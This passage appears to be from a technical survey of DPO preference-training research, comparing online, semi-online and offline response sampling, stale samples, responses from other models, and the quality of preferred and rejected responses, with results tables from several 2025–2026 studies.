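Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because every DPO run used the same fixed reference and β = 0.01. The prompts were 1,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model supplied the labels, and two versions of GPT-4 served as judges.

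| Sampler refreshed | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Every update | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |

The online and semi-online runs beat the offline run by a wide margin on most measures. The effect of a slightly stale sampler depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, refreshing the sampler every 10 updates lowered the score by 7.4 points with GPT-4o as the judge, but by only 0.7 with the other judge.

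The amount of distinct data may still differ. A run of 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each passes over the 1,000 prompts 48 times. If the offline run reused one saved set of responses, it trained on the same pairs in every pass, while the online run got new ones. Online policies also wrote increasingly long answers because the reward model favours length. The AlpacaEval scores adjust for length, but other flaws in the reward model could have a similar effect.

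Refreshing every 100 updates worked well in mathematics but made chat training too unstable to use. The two tasks differed in several settings. Chat used a β one-tenth as large, so the same change in implicit reward moves the log-probabilities ten times as far. It also had so few prompts that 100 updates took about three passes through them. Coverage depends on how far the policy has moved since the last refresh, so a number of updates that is safe in one task may be far too many in another.

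*GAC* (2026) tested the effect of stale samples on another algorithm, GRPO, using seven reasoning benchmarks. With a staleness of 16, where zero means on-policy, existing off-policy methods scored 4 to 5 points below on-policy training for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Correcting the gradients raised the average to 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training. At a staleness of 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed.

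*AsyncOPD* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on responses the student has written. Stale responses did little harm when the loss used the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's distribution. They did more harm with the reverse KL divergence, which weights errors by the student's current probabilities.

Stale responses should harm DPO less than GRPO if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because π\* then minimises the DPO loss under any fixed sampler that covers all the responses. A stale sampler can still slow training or waste labels. GRPO estimates the gradient of the current policy's average reward, so samples from an older policy bias the estimate unless the algorithm corrects for them. Neither 2026 study compares the two methods directly.

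### When another model writes the responses

On-policy data can also be worse than offline data, especially if the starting model writes poor responses. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds, using every combination of offline and on-policy pairs. The offline responses came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many models. The preference model PairRM labelled both kinds of data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

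| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Offline | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Offline, then offline | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Offline, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then offline | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, gained more from offline pairs at first. After a round of training on those pairs, it gained more from its own responses. Phi-2 changed too little in either direction to support a firm conclusion.

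Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into an early stage that needs diverse responses and a later stage that needs good ones. The coverage theory suggests a similar explanation, that Zephyr may rarely have produced the kind of answer the labeller preferred, so it learned little from comparing its own responses. Offline training more than doubled the average length of its answers, while on-policy training lengthened them by only 55%. Zephyr's results therefore fit the prediction that data with better coverage can beat on-policy data in the first round. But the responses also differed in quality and diversity, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure coverage directly.

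Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, held more of these factors constant. They sampled five responses per prompt from either the model being trained or another model, and paired the best with the worst according to the same reward model. They also tried pairs with one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. GPT-4o mini judged the final answers, with these win rates:

| Source of responses | Llama-2-7B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Llama-3.2-1B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
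|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.6% | 8.9% | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Model's own | 22.4% | 16.7% | 22.8% | 18.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.9% | 11.6% | 24.6% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 10.4% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| One from each, reward model picks | 14.1% | 10.6% | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| One from each, Gemma always wins | 13.3% | 6.7% | 10.3% | 14.9% |

Llama-2 did much better when trained on its own responses than on Gemma's. For the smaller Llama-3.2, Gemma's responses gave slightly better results on AlpacaEval and worse results on Arena-Hard. All the pairs of a model's own responses came from the starting model, so the advantage of training on them, where there was one, doesn't depend on updating the sampler during training.

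The last two rows use the same responses and differ only in the labels. Always labelling Gemma's response as preferred halved Llama-3.2's AlpacaEval win rate compared with using the reward model's labels, although its Arena-Hard score was slightly higher. Huang and Goyal found that policies trained with these fixed labels had learned differences in style between the two sources, such as Gemma's greater use of emojis. When each response in a pair comes from a different model, labelling by source can train the policy to distinguish the two models instead of better answers from worse ones.

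### Does the preferred response have to be good?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* examines the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately. Its experiments trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model fine-tuned only with supervised learning, on UltraFeedback prompts with five responses each. A reward model ranked the responses. The results are averages of three runs.

Pairing the best response with the worst gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.5%. Replacing the rejected response with the second-best lowered it to 33.6%, while replacing the preferred response with the second-worst lowered it to 25.8%. In another test, widening the reward gap without changing the preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

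On-policy responses helped most when the preferred responses in the other data were good. Mixing in 10% on-policy responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were high-quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. A 20% share was no better than 10%.

The same paper shows how a partly online sampler can reduce DPO to imitation when a fixed set of good responses supplies every winner and the current policy supplies every loser. When β is small, each pair's gradient is roughly the same as in the mathematics run that refreshed the reference at every update. The average of ∇log π(y) over a policy's own samples is always zero, so the loser's term cancels on average, leaving the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the winners. On UltraFeedback, this version of online DPO scored 37.6% and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8%. On another dataset, the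 scores were 19.0% and 18.7%. Fresh rejected responses therefore add little when the winners are fixed in advance. This setup also has no labeller to identify cases where the policy's own response is better.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on pairs of responses that are no better than its own. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, a small model wrote the preferred response and an even smaller one wrote the rejected response, and no judge checked the order. The table compares these pairs with the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge.

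| Training pairs | Average over 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 57.5 on the same 11 benchmarks, close to the starting model's score. Its responses were still useful because they were better than the smaller model's. When Geng and colleagues later had GPT-4o label these pairs, 80.5% of its labels agreed with the rule that the larger model's response wins.

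They also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the difference in quality between the paired responses until the difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Improving the preferred responses helped until they were roughly as good as the starting model's own, but made little difference beyond that. Two pairings, which preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models, made the policy worse than before training. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell during training, so the policy may have been unlearning good behaviour.

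These findings seem to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which found that preferred responses are important. This may be because that paper's low-quality preferred responses were worse than what Tülu-3-8B-SFT could already write. The measures also differ, as that paper's largest effects are on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues mostly report an average over many tasks.

In another of their experiments, DPO extrapolated beyond its data. They trained a Llama model to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. This raised the average number of headings from 5.9 to 81.1, whereas fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone lowered it to 4.4. No pair contained an answer with dozens of headings, so no label penalised such answers. Without coverage, generalisation from shared features can fail badly. With on-policy sampling, a sensible labeller would start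 comparing such answers as soon as the policy produced them.

Geng and colleagues show that a cheap offline source can match an expensive one. Their main comparison is between fixed datasets, so it doesn't show whether fresh on-policy pairs would do better still.

### Responses the student would hardly ever write

Offline pairs can also fail because the model assigns the responses too low a probability. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) reused answers that a teacher model had written during its own reinforcement learning. They trained five smaller student models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems. An automatic checker had already marked the answers, so students trained on the same teacher's data received the same kind of labels.

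DPO matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers for most students. It failed for Gemma-2-2B, whose accuracy stayed close to its starting level. LFM2.5-1.2B also did worse with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning for one of the two teachers. These two students assigned the lowest probability to the teacher's correct answers.

With one teacher, a round of fine-tuning on easy problems before DPO raised Gemma's accuracy on MATH500 from 4.3% to 17.1%. For the three students that already assigned the answers fairly high probability, it changed accuracy by at most three points.

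The exact-gradient theory doesn't predict this failure, because the reference policy doesn't affect how a tabular policy's implicit rewards change under uniform sampling. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that in a neural network, early steps on very unlikely responses can create large gaps in implicit reward, which flatten the loss before the model has learned a useful distinction.

Even a perfect fit might not help much, because bounded rewards limit how far π\* can raise a response's probability. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, so a solution that starts at a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ will still almost never appear. Training on it can improve the model only by changing the probabilities of other, more likely solutions.

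The comparison between students doesn't isolate this cause, because Gemma also comes from a different model family and was already weak at mathematics. The extra fine-tuning doesn't isolate it either, because it teaches the student to solve problems as well as making the teacher's answers more likely. Each configuration had only one training run. For Gemma, supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers to which it already assigned the highest probability beat the two-stage method by 4.7 points with one teacher and 1.1 with the other, so choosing better answers to imitate helped more than adding DPO.
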